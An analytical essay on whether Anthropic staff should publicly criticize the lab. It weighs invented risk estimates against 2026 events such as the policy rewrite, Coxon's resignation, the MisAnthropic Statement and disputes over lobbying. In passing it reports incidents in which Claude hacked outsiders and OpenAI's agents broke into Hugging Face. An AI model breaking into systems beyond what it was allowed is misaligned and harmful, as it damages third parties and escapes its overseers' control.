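The senior figure's row overstates the case for publishing. Recruits and reporters know her name, so her criticism would do more damage than a junior engineer's, and she has less need to publish because she can speak to the chief executive. B should count only what publishing adds to a private complaint. If she already has an 8 percent chance of getting the repair by asking for it, publishing adds 2 percentage points, and her break-even L falls back to 1 percent. The fear of weakening the lab is therefore a better reason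 for senior staff to keep quiet in public than for junior staff, provided managers listen to senior staff in private.

With a leak, almost everything depends on what is in it. A document that reveals how Anthropic trains its models could save a rival months of work, and it would do so without a single recruit changing their mind. A document showing that the company skipped a safety test gives rivals nothing they can build with, and the company can't easily wave it away. When somebody gave the press Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, its head of federal affairs promised within days to revise the part that would override state laws, as Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reports. (The company had already sent the draft to several congressional offices, so the leaker may not have worked there.)

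On these numbers, an ordinary employee with a serious and fixable complaint should usually publish it. But the numbers are made up, and someone who believes the lab is safer could still justify silence by choosing a larger D.

### What the lead is worth

The size of D depends on how differently Anthropic would behave in first place from the rival that might replace it. The exchange between Calvin and Amodei in October 2026 is the fullest public argument about Anthropic's conduct over the preceding year. Calvin named nine things. Four were about building faster:

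- a team designing the company's own chips
- deals for $500 billion worth of computing power
- heavy use of computing inside the company to speed up AI research
- the fact that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks

Two were about rules. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down alone, and it had written a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with nothing binding on models it uses only internally. The remaining three were the comment about second place, the draft bill, and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals, but it later walked this back.

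Amodei answered that the first four were ordinary business and predated his September call for a slower pace. He defended the two rule changes as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that the company could have handled the last three better. He then gave his own list, which included the support for SB 53, the biological safeguards, a delay of the Mythos model, a clash with the Pentagon, support for export controls on chips, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5 percent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these cost the company a lot, but thinks that in several cases it had little choice.

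The "ordinary business" answer is a reasonable defense of Anthropic's conduct, but it lowers D. If any frontier lab would buy the computing power and automate the research, then having Anthropic in front doesn't prevent either. Some things on Amodei's list might still depend on which lab leads. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI is ceasing to support export controls, so if OpenAI gained influence at Anthropic's expense, the controls would lose a powerful advocate. Nobody knows how many points of catastrophe risk that would add.

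### The policy rewrite of February 2026

The fifth item on Calvin's list, the loosening of the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, matters most to the value of D. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, quote the company's description of what replaced the old commitments, "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards". Mowshowitz, in the second of two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists the parts that he thinks matter most:

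- a report on the overall risk every three to six months
- a roadmap of planned safety work
- points at which the chief executive, the board and others can veto a big advance in capability

Anthropic can change any of this whenever it likes. He concludes that the arrangement rests on trust.

The company gave several reasons for changing its policy. If responsible developers paused while less careful ones went ahead, the outcome could be "a world that is less safe". The company had intended the old policy to build an industry consensus, but none had formed. The policy also conflicted with the mood in Washington. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that commitments made alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the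 commitments, supported the change, arguing that such specific promises had been a mistake from the start. On the day of the announcement, the defense secretary gave Amodei an ultimatum over the company's safeguards, but Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between the ultimatum and the policy change.

Anthropic's first reason has the same form as the employee's reason for silence. The company and the employee each decline to do something that would ordinarily be right, because a less careful rival would gain from it. Both may be reasoning soundly. But each time the company acts on this reasoning, it becomes a little more like its rivals, which weakens the employee's reason for staying silent.

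The effect is strongest in a close race. Under the old rule, an Anthropic that reached a dangerous capability was supposed to stop even if OpenAI was a week behind. Since February it has promised to hold back only when it has a significant lead. The two labs are therefore likely to behave most alike when the gap between them is small, which is the only time one employee's essay could change who is ahead. When Anthropic is far ahead, its restraint may matter a great deal, but one essay won't erase a long lead. It is hard to find a situation in which L and D are both large. The six-week delay in November is a reason not to take this argument too far, since Amodei presented it as a voluntary step, and Anthropic's conduct may turn out to be better than its written policy requires.

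In the first of those posts, Mowshowitz makes a different complaint, that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which he thinks makes it harder for labs and governments to trust one another's promises in future. He does credit the company with announcing the change openly. If he is right, Anthropic is less able than it was in 2025 to lead the others into an agreement from first place.

### Whether rivals follow, and how hard the problem is

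D also depends on whether other developers copy the leader. In its own review of the old policy, which Mowshowitz summarizes, Anthropic claimed some success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar frameworks, and state laws in California and New York then made such frameworks compulsory. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, objects that similar frameworks don't prove that Anthropic caused them, because the labs were all under the same regulatory pressure. The sequence fits Anthropic's account somewhat better than no influence at all. But it comes from years when Anthropic was publishing new commitments, so it doesn't show what other developers will copy now that the leading example is a set of goals.

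Amodei's account of recruits explaining their choice is more direct evidence, though it comes from the head of the company that benefits. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to seem like a good cultural fit, which would give rival companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

D may also depend on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic looks great to someone who believes the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that if they are much harder than that, the outlook is grim whoever leads. On this view, D is low both when safety is easy enough for a careless lab to manage and when it is so hard that even a careful lab will fail.

 

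The most frightened employees may therefore have the least reason to think Anthropic's lead is worth 4 points. Carlsmith wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right thing to do. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei hasn't explained how he would find out.

Finally, D is a net figure. If a leading Anthropic speeds up the whole field, as Amodei accepts, the lost time adds back some of the risk that its good example removes. Someone who thinks the acceleration does more harm than the example does good would give D a negative value, and so would see no reason to stay silent for fear of weakening the lab.

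### What the autumn's criticism cost Anthropic

Anthropic faced more public criticism between September and November 2026 than ever before. The critics were Coxon, Calvin and a group of Nobel laureates and technologists, who said on 18 November that it was not a safe AI company. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq the next day. Mint reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. According to Nolan, its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the close of the first day and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

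The first day's close is weak evidence that criticism is harmless, and the later fall is weak evidence that it does harm, because nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without the critics. Investors were also reacting to other events that autumn, including Amodei's decision to delay a training run and the hacks by OpenAI's agents, which may have made Anthropic look better by comparison. And a share price measures expected profits, whereas L is about who has the most capable models, and a company can lose a third of its market value without any delay to its research.

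There is even less evidence on hiring and sales. No published figures appear to show whether recruitment sped up or slowed after September, or whether customers left. The lab's quarterly results as a listed company should eventually provide some evidence on sales, but they won't separate the effect of criticism from that of a new model or a price cut.

Anthropic's flotation gives some reason to worry less. The company raised more money than any before it, even though its critics were at their loudest when it went to investors. If criticism does end Anthropic's lead, it seems unlikely to do so soon by leaving the company short of money.

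Criticism is more likely to weaken Anthropic by changing who works there. Some prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the run-up to the listing, and Nolan's sources say it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. If criticism put off safety-minded recruits while everyone else kept applying, Anthropic would keep its lead but become less careful, a harm that L × D leaves out. Loyal staff could take this as a reason to put less pressure on the company, though its critics could take it as a reason for more.

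Carlsmith's worry about concentration counts against this fear, since some of those recruits might do more good at a non-profit, in government or at another lab.

### Whether criticism gets results

The estimate of B depends on a 2 percent chance that the lab repairs something serious. Events in the autumn suggest that Anthropic does respond to criticism, at least when many people are watching. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reports that a "relatively unknown" engineer quit and called for a pause, and that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then echoed the call to slow down. Amodei also answered Calvin publicly and at length, and admitted mistakes.

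The order of events doesn't prove that Coxon influenced anybody. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and Amodei may have been planning his essay for weeks. Admitting that a letter was badly worded is also much easier than changing how the company trains its models. A well-aimed criticism probably has a far greater than 2 percent chance of getting some response, but the chance that it leads to a change that lowers catastrophe risk by 2 percentage points could be far below 2 percent.

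Amodei's theory of the race to the top gives another reason to expect results. If a few recruits can change a company's behavior by saying why they turned it down, then a few employees should be able to change Anthropic's by saying why they left. They would exert the same market pressure, and they would know more about the company than the recruits did. Anyone who believes this pressure strongly affects OpenAI has reason to expect it to have some effect on Anthropic too.

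### Estimates that depend on what insiders withhold

To do this calculation honestly, an employee needs to know how careful Anthropic is, how careful its rivals are, and how often criticism leads to a fix. Much of that information is known to people who are deciding whether to keep quiet.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that employees would estimate D at 4 points from Anthropic's public record, but at 1 point if every employee published the failings they knew about. Each employee thinks that a critical essay has a 2 percent chance of making the company lose its lead, and that B is 0.04 points. Using the public record, each estimates the expected harm at 2 percent of 4 points, or 0.08, which is more than B, and stays silent. With the full record, each would estimate the harm at 0.02 and publish. They all reason correctly from what they can see, but their silence keeps the failings out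 of the public record, so D still looks like 4 points.

An employee knows more than the public, but in a company of 5,000 one person sees only a small part and can easily mistake a failing they know about for an exception. Their view of rivals is also skewed, because people who left OpenAI have tended to be blunter than people who left Anthropic. OpenAI's faults are therefore better known, and the gap between the two labs may look wider than it is.

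B has the same problem. Some of Anthropic's staff have to criticize it publicly before anyone can learn whether it corrects itself in response. If hardly anyone does, there will be too few cases to justify an estimate of 2 percent rather than 0.2 or 20, and a cautious employee may take the lack of successes as a sign that criticism doesn't work.

Silence can also hide evidence that would help the company's case. In an interview reported in NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026), Clark said that Anthropic had slowed down "multiple times in our history", but he didn't say what it had slowed, when, or for how long. If those delays were long and expensive, they would be good evidence for a large D, but outsiders can't count them. Clark acknowledged the general difficulty: "We don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying."

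Carlsmith's essay shows how the information goes missing without anyone intending it. Before he joined Anthropic, he had heard that its culture suffered from groupthink and that its staff were overconfident about how far the company would put safety ahead of ordinary commercial incentives. He found this hard to assess from outside and planned to make up his mind after seeing the culture up close. His verdict would be one of the most useful inputs to D anyone could supply. But he also wrote that he wouldn't consider it his duty to speak out whenever he disagreed with the company, which is a normal decision for a new employee. If most of his colleagues have decided the same, a reader can't tell from their silence whether the rumors were false.

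## The fear of helping rivals and opponents of regulation

An employee who criticizes Anthropic in public cannot control who repeats the criticism. She may hope that regulators or members of Congress will use it to make the company more careful, but a lobbyist who wants no AI rules at all can also quote it, and so can a competitor's sales team. She may fear that it will mostly help people who want less regulation or who want a different company to win.

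For criticism to do this kind of harm, someone hostile has to notice it and get something from it that they didn't already have, usually the critic's credibility. A lobbyist who calls Anthropic's safety work a pose has an obvious motive, whereas a safety researcher who has worked there seems to be speaking against her own interest. Listeners then have to accept the lobbyist's conclusion rather than hers. This last step is the least certain, because the claim that Anthropic is careless is at least as good a reason to regulate it as to ignore its advice about regulation.

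Suppose a good safety law has probability v of passing if she stays silent and u if she publishes, and that the law would lower the risk of catastrophe by W. The harm her criticism does through politics is then

(v − u) × W

To use invented numbers, if opponents who quote her lower the law's chances by 2 percentage points and supporters who quote her raise them by 3, u is larger than v and the harm is negative, because the essay raises the law's chances by 1 point overall. An employee who imagines only opponents reading the essay will leave out the supporters' effect and overestimate the harm.

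### Why staff might expect attacks

Anthropic's staff have real opponents to worry about, including David Sacks. On his podcast in May 2025, he called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries, but said that Anthropic was exaggerating them and that people should be concerned about its agenda. In October he accused the company of regulatory capture. He also thought its lobbying threatened American AI startups, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), an article sympathetic to him. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal, which he attributed to Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, for a body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and predicted that China would win if the United States adopted it.

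Sacks claims that Anthropic overstates the danger and that the rules it wants would favor Anthropic. An insider could supply evidence for either claim. A policy employee who reported that the company had shaped a bill to burden smaller firms would give Sacks the proof he lacks. But if the report were true, the public would also have a strong interest in hearing it.

The federal government has already punished Anthropic for defying it. The company bars customers from using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and in February 2026 it publicly refused to drop these limits for the military. President Trump responded by ordering the government to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic's prospectus, as described in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026),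 says the department also suggested that it might force the company to comply by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Nine months later the two sides were still in court.

The dispute gives employees good reason to think that criticism can do political damage. In the spring of 2026, an engineer who wrote that Anthropic enforced its usage limits carelessly would have undercut the company's claim to be standing on principle. The company evidently expects more trouble. Its IPO filing warned investors that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Companies list almost every possible risk in these filings, so the warning would mean little if the February episode hadn't already happened.

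Pressure on Anthropic for supporting regulation also predates the Trump administration. In August 2024 it gave lukewarm support to SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, warned Anthropic that its customers were "actively paying attention to how decelerationist your policy people make you". From the New World's *E/acc Cancel Culture?* quotes him approvingly and names Anthropic as a whole as a suitable boycott target. Its author was much more reluctant to go after individual employees because he knew that people inside these companies disagree.

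### What people did with Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 gives the best evidence of who picks up an insider's criticism. David Sacks picked up Coxon's and demanded an investigation of Anthropic and a halt to its flotation until the facts were clear, according to Perfil's *David Sacks exige investigar a Anthropic y frenar su salida a bolsa*. The Argentine paper treated this as the White House's position and thought the flotation was in doubt, but Anthropic listed in November. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* describes Sacks as a former adviser by then, which would make the demand much less threatening.

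Sacks also told CBS News that Amodei should either explain how Anthropic could make advanced AI safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it". An employee afraid of helping a different winner could cite this as a clear example, because a prominent opponent of slowing down was calling for someone else to run the careful lab a few days after a safety-minded researcher resigned. But his argument relied more on Amodei's views than on Coxon's. It made no sense to Sacks that a man who thought frontier AI might end humanity was running a frontier AI company. Amodei had talked about that danger for years and had published his call for a slower pace the weekend before, so Sacks could have said the same even if Coxon had posted nothing.

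Some of Sacks's allies tried to discredit Coxon instead of citing him as an authority. Amuse on X's pro-Sacks newsletter *Follow the Power* points out that The Wall Street Journal published its story roughly 18 minutes before Coxon posted his thread, and that advocates of AI regulation were among the first to share the thread. It traces grants from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, to several of these advocates' organizations, but concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing any of the posts.

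The newsletter's best argument is that Coxon produced no memo, data or incident that Anthropic had concealed. When WIRED asked him whether the company was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet," so the newsletter could dismiss his complaint as a forecast. Coxon may have had nothing more to reveal. But an insider who knows of a specific failing and omits it to spare the lab can be dismissed in the same way. The omission makes her warning easier to dismiss and doesn't stop opponents of regulation from using it.

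Other people used the resignation for nearly opposite purposes. Public Citizen, a consumer group, responded with a statement from its director of federal AI policy. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had revived a bipartisan push for a federal safety law and brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) described both companies as using the post to advertise their safety efforts and present themselves as cautious leaders just before they sought money from investors. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

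Few people, if any, seem to have become more opposed to regulation because of Coxon. Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX", but he had shown little interest in new AI rules before. Sacks had already been attacking Anthropic for more than a year. Only the senators seem to have changed course, and they moved toward a law by reviving a bill. Reviving a bill is far from passing one, and a single resignation is a small sample, but the case suggests that supporters of regulation can gain at least as much as its opponents when a critic calls a lab too reckless.

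### The MisAnthropic Statement

The fear looks more justified in the case of the MisAnthropic Statement, a short public letter released on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, organized it. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They say the company uses its image of safety to attract investors, employees and the public. They also say, in the Spanish wording given in ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026), that it has quietly weakened its commitments and pressed for regulation that benefits only itself. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge readers to reject its attempt to amass power "in the name of the greater good".

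At least 80 people signed, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They make an odd group:

- Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to slow or stop the race to build superintelligence.
- Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, and George Hotz want AI to advance faster.
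- Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.
- The academics include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, directly attacked the safer-lab premise when he said that people who disagree about almost everything all see the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

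Soares and Verdon can be allies here because neither has a reason to protect Anthropic's position. Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame that the race threatens everyone whichever company wins it. Verdon wants the field to move faster, and Anthropic lobbies for rules. But an employee who accepts the safer-lab premise could agree with every sentence about the weakened commitments and still refuse to sign, because she expects Verdon to benefit.

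She would have some grounds for that. Sacks had been making a similar complaint about self-serving regulation for a year, and now prominent safety advocates were making it too. On the day of the flotation, The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* used the letter to argue against AI regulation in general. It claimed that Anthropic and the people denouncing it both want to move power from ordinary people to a central authority. The letter gave a hostile writer a new chance to attack proposals from the safety advocates who signed it, including controls on AI chips and a ban on superintelligence.

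The signatories' interests also make it hard to say who gained. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that Babuschkin's old company competes with Anthropic. If investors had taken Tegmark's advice to think twice, some of their money might have gone to developers he likes even less. The letter contains no specific request to investors and no demand for a law, perhaps because signatories who want opposite things could not have agreed on either.

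### Would outsiders make the case anyway?

Insiders don't appear to have supplied the contents of the MisAnthropic Statement, so it isn't strong evidence that they should stay quiet. None of the signatories named in press reports is a current Anthropic employee, and CAIS's main charges rest largely on documents that Anthropic published. The company publicly announced its February change of policy, and its filing for investors described what Mint quotes as a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The hardest accusation to check from public documents is that Anthropic has privately argued for federal rules to override state ones.

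Staff discretion would not have prevented every attack on Anthropic. In August 2026, before Coxon resigned, The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* was already arguing that the company's safety talk hid a wish to control the technology. It repeated a popular joke comparing Anthropic to someone who thinks guns are so dangerous that only he should own them. Its evidence was Anthropic's refusal to sign a July letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI, Google, Meta and hundreds of other companies had signed the letter.

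An employee's silence therefore does little to hinder people like these. But her criticism could add considerable authority to their case. A serving member of Anthropic's alignment team would have been the headline, while one more professor on the list would have made no difference. The danger is greatest when she reveals something outsiders couldn't have found out, or puts her criticism in a form that opponents can use without the rest of her argument. If she repeats a known complaint, v and u are nearly equal and there is little political harm to weigh.

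Acting on this would be a problem because regulators also need the information that outsiders can't find out. She would be withholding her most useful information from them because others could use it too.

The same caution affects organizations outside the lab. According to Exame, Hendrycks told Gizmodo that some groups privately agreed with the letter but didn't sign for fear of damaging relationships or losing funding. He didn't name the groups, and he has an interest in making the letter's support look wider than the list of signatories. The researcher Nathan Lambert, who has criticized Anthropic, didn't sign because he thought the text was too strong.

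### Silence about the lab's own lobbying

The case for keeping quiet also assumes that the lab supports good regulation. If the lab is weakening a safety law, staff who say nothing for fear of helping opponents of regulation may be helping the lab oppose it. People disagree about whether Anthropic has done this, and its record contains evidence for both views.

SB 1047 is the earliest major case. Anthropic proposed changes to the bill in 2024 and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. California's governor vetoed the bill. CAIS counts Anthropic's conduct as resistance, and accuses the company of also resisting New York's RAISE Act and the AEGIS Act. Samin goes further, claiming that Anthropic lobbied against making policies like its own compulsory, and that Jack Clark's account of existential risk in meetings with officials differs little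 from that of OpenAI's lobbyists. He offers no records of such meetings and tells readers to ask the officials.

Anthropic's defenders can point to SB 53, the California transparency law the company supported in 2025. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had played a key role in the law when doing so was "politically perilous". He added that the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, and that other participants had held the bill back. CAIS argues more generally that Anthropic supports rules it can already comply with and resists those that would restrict its plans.

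These accounts of SB 53 are compatible. A law can be easy for a company to obey, and supporting it can still hurt the company if that angers the White House. Anthropic's behavior toward a rule it couldn't already meet would help to settle the matter. Its claim that it asked for a stronger SB 53 is relevant, but Amodei didn't say which provisions it wanted. A member of the policy team could name them, and if they were impressive, that would do more to rebut CAIS than another statement of the company's values.

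The draft federal bill that leaked in the autumn of 2026 is better documented, because people could read it. It combined new federal rules for frontier developers with language overriding parts of state law. Calvin objected that it seemed designed to prevent states from blocking dangerous AI systems, and that it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block them instead. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

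Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft turned ideas the company had been promoting for months into legal language, and that it left out some things the company would like to see in law. Since 2024, he wrote, Anthropic had held that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. The draft kept state laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and state common law on liability. It aimed to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and poor safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. He also said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't restrain regulation.

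Cimino and Mowshowitz disagree mostly over how to interpret a company's draft bill. Cimino treated it as part of a negotiation in which the company has to allow for what Congress will accept. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulating a bill is showing what it is asking for, which suggested to him that Anthropic would be content with a compromise he finds unacceptable. He didn't think the proposed federal standard was very strong.

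Nobody has established who gave the draft to the press. The loudest complaints came from people who want stricter rules. This is unsurprising, because someone who wants a weak law has little use for the news that a lab is trying to weaken it. Sacks could still have cited the draft as proof that Anthropic writes its own regulations. But of all the things an employee might reveal, lobbying against safety rules is among the least likely to help opponents of regulation.

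Most employees also know little about policy. In online discussions in 2024, people who followed AI policy complained that Anthropic's technical staff were uneasy about its political work but deferred to the policy team because they considered policy complicated and outside their field. The critics worried that if the company did undermine regulation, the staff they were relying on to object wouldn't notice. One former employee had been sad to hear Anthropic's leaders say that it was too early to regulate, but he wasn't confident enough in his judgment to press the point. He still expected Anthropic to do more for policies he liked than any other lab would. Samin advised the staff to "stop deferring to Dario on politics."

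Some deference to the policy team is sensible, since a researcher who has never read a statute could easily mistake an ordinary amendment for sabotage and embarrass herself and the company. The complaint also predates SB 53, which gave Anthropic's defenders the positive example its critics had been asking for. But a researcher who isn't sure whether her employer is lobbying well can't be sure that criticizing it would set back regulation, because both judgments require the same knowledge of politics. If she trusts the policy team about the lobbying but relies on her own fears about what criticism would do, she will stay quiet whatever the company is doing.

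### Experiments on admitting faults

No published experiment appears to have tested what happens when an employee criticizes their AI lab in front of a hostile audience. Research on vaccines, trials and group loyalty covers parts of the problem.

During the pandemic, health officials faced a similar choice about whether to disclose the drawbacks of a vaccine they wanted people to take. Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, ran preregistered experiments on representative samples of more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Participants read a vague description of a vaccine, one that disclosed good features, or one that disclosed bad features. Disclosing bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't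 make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

An employee who is afraid of helping opponents fears something like the drop in acceptance, and the experiment suggests that she is right to expect one. It also suggests that reassurance may achieve little while losing trust, which matters for a company that wants people to believe its warnings. The comparison has limits. The health authorities were disclosing their own bad news, whereas an employee discloses the company's without its permission. The experiments measured people's immediate responses, without an opponent like Sacks telling them what the disclosure proved. And officials had good reason to think that more vaccination was better, but it is far from clear that the public should be more accepting of Anthropic.

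Trial lawyers sometimes reveal damaging facts about their own client before the other side can, a tactic known as "stealing thunder." Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The effects of stealing thunder in criminal and civil trials*, tested it on 257 students who judged a criminal case and 148 who judged a civil one. Some never encountered the damaging evidence, some got it from the opposing lawyer, and others got it first from the side it hurt. The evidence did less damage when that side raised it first than when the opposing lawyer did, apparently because that side then seemed more credible.

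This is good advice for Anthropic's management, who can speak for the company. It applies to an employee only if the fault is likely to come out anyway and readers credit the lab for her candor, which they might not do if she has just resigned. *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) also found that stealing thunder stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors it was a tactic. Sacks has been telling the public since May 2025 that Anthropic's frankness about danger is a strategy, so the company may get less credit for its admissions than a defendant would, at least from people who listen to him. An employee who has given up her shares is harder to dismiss as strategic, though Coxon's critics tried.

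The psychologists Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) found in *"It's OK if we say it, but you can't"* that people reacted less defensively to criticism of their group when the critic belonged to it. In *Keeping it in-house*, Hornsey and colleagues (2005) found that people reacted worse to criticism made in front of outsiders than to criticism made within the group. For *United we stand*, Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois (2010) gave Indonesian Muslims a criticism of Muslims that came from either a Muslim or a Christian. The Muslim critic normally got a better hearing, but not when the researchers had reminded participants of conflict between the two religions.

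Most people feel less loyalty to an employer than to their nation or religion, so the effects may be weaker at a company, even one with a mission. But an Anthropic employee who spoke up in the autumn of 2026 was criticizing her group in front of outsiders during a conflict, which is when, going by these studies, colleagues would react most coldly. The studies measured how members felt about the critic and the criticism, not whether the outsiders went on to harm the group. An employee who feels that a colleague has betrayed the lab could easily mistake that feeling for evidence that the lab has been harmed. The resentment isn't inevitable, since at least one of Coxon's former colleagues told the others it was good that he had gone public.

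## Staying quiet to keep influence inside

Colleagues who resent a critic may also stop listening to her. An employee who expects this may avoid objecting publicly so that managers will still consult her on more important matters. James Thomson saw American officials reason this way about the war in Vietnam. He worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and after leaving he tried to explain why officials who doubted the war had done so little to stop it.

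### Thomson's account of the Vietnam decisions

Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, partly blamed the "effectiveness" trap for Vietnam. An official's effectiveness was a mixture of training, style and connections, and the worst thing colleagues could whisper about him was that he was losing it. To keep it, he had to limit which issues he fought over. In front of the president or a cabinet secretary, the temptation to give way on one issue so as to be effective on later ones was "overwhelming". The same reasoning kept officials from resigning in protest, because staying gave them at least a chance to prevent a few bad things.

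Some officials dissented anyway, and Thomson described how the government made them feel welcome. When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. They occasionally asked him to make his case, and then the escalation continued. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given his side a full hearing. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters and admitted that he had enjoyed it himself when his White House boss introduced him as his "favorite dove".

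The administration also used its doubters to calm outside critics. Thomson's senior colleague on East Asia, who also doubted the war, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations, answering letters from important critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. He had orders to keep these people away from the policymakers. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

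Ball's experience is closer to the situation at an AI lab than the effectiveness trap is. People in the trap stay quiet even internally, whereas the case for holding back public criticism leaves lab employees free to complain to managers. Ball did complain internally. He was very senior and his colleagues regularly heard him out, but the war kept growing. An employee can judge her influence by how many decisions changed because she spoke, not by how many meetings she attended.

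Thomson conceded that matters might have gotten worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. He was writing about a case in which the dissenters lost, so his essay can't be used to estimate how often quiet dissent works. The officials he described also had less to gain by leaving than lab employees do. An official who resigned over Vietnam gave up access to the one government that could end American involvement, but a safety researcher who leaves one lab can often do similar work at another lab or a non-profit.

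### Whether speaking publicly costs influence

In September 2025, safety researchers inside and outside the labs argued online about whether lab employees should stay quiet to keep their influence. An essay had urged employees who would prefer an international ban on dangerous AI to say so publicly. It warned that a lab could otherwise gradually narrow what an employee was willing to do, through compromises that each seemed reasonable at the time. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, disagreed and gave a frank defense of staying quiet.

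Nanda didn't think a ban was politically realistic, but much of his argument would apply to other public statements. He expected a statement either to go unnoticed and achieve nothing, or to attract attention and annoy colleagues who saw it causing trouble for the lab. He worried that senior people would come to see safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers and listen to them less. He was sure this had already happened to some extent, since leaders at other labs had watched safety staff leave OpenAI in waves and seen what looked like an attempted coup there. He wasn't worried that the company would fire anyone, because that would risk creating a martyr. To change opinion inside a lab, he recommended writing an internal memo or posting the best examples of alarming AI behavior in popular staff channels.

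If Nanda is right, a critic reduces other people's influence as well as their own. When a former employee criticizes the lab, executives who blame safety researchers as a group may listen less to those who still work there. Even people who have resigned therefore have a reason to hold back, at least if they care about their old colleagues' work.

Another point Nanda made weakens his case. He said that a large company doesn't behave like a single person. The staff who decide who may talk to journalists are different from those who train the models or handle security, and their attitudes may be largely unrelated. He was arguing that an employee can't infer much from a strict press office about whether engineers will take safety advice. By the same reasoning, annoying the press office shouldn't much reduce her influence with the engineers. His worry mainly applies to the few senior executives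 who would both hear about the embarrassment and make important safety decisions.

In reply, Nate Soares, who wants a global halt, agreed that for a researcher with no public profile, a brave attempt to change minds inside the lab is probably better than a public statement. He thought as few as 12 respected people at one lab could make it easier for their colleagues to say everyone should stop. Nanda thought it would be hard to find 50 lab employees, out of thousands, who would publicly call for a shutdown, and doubted that a handful would make a difference.

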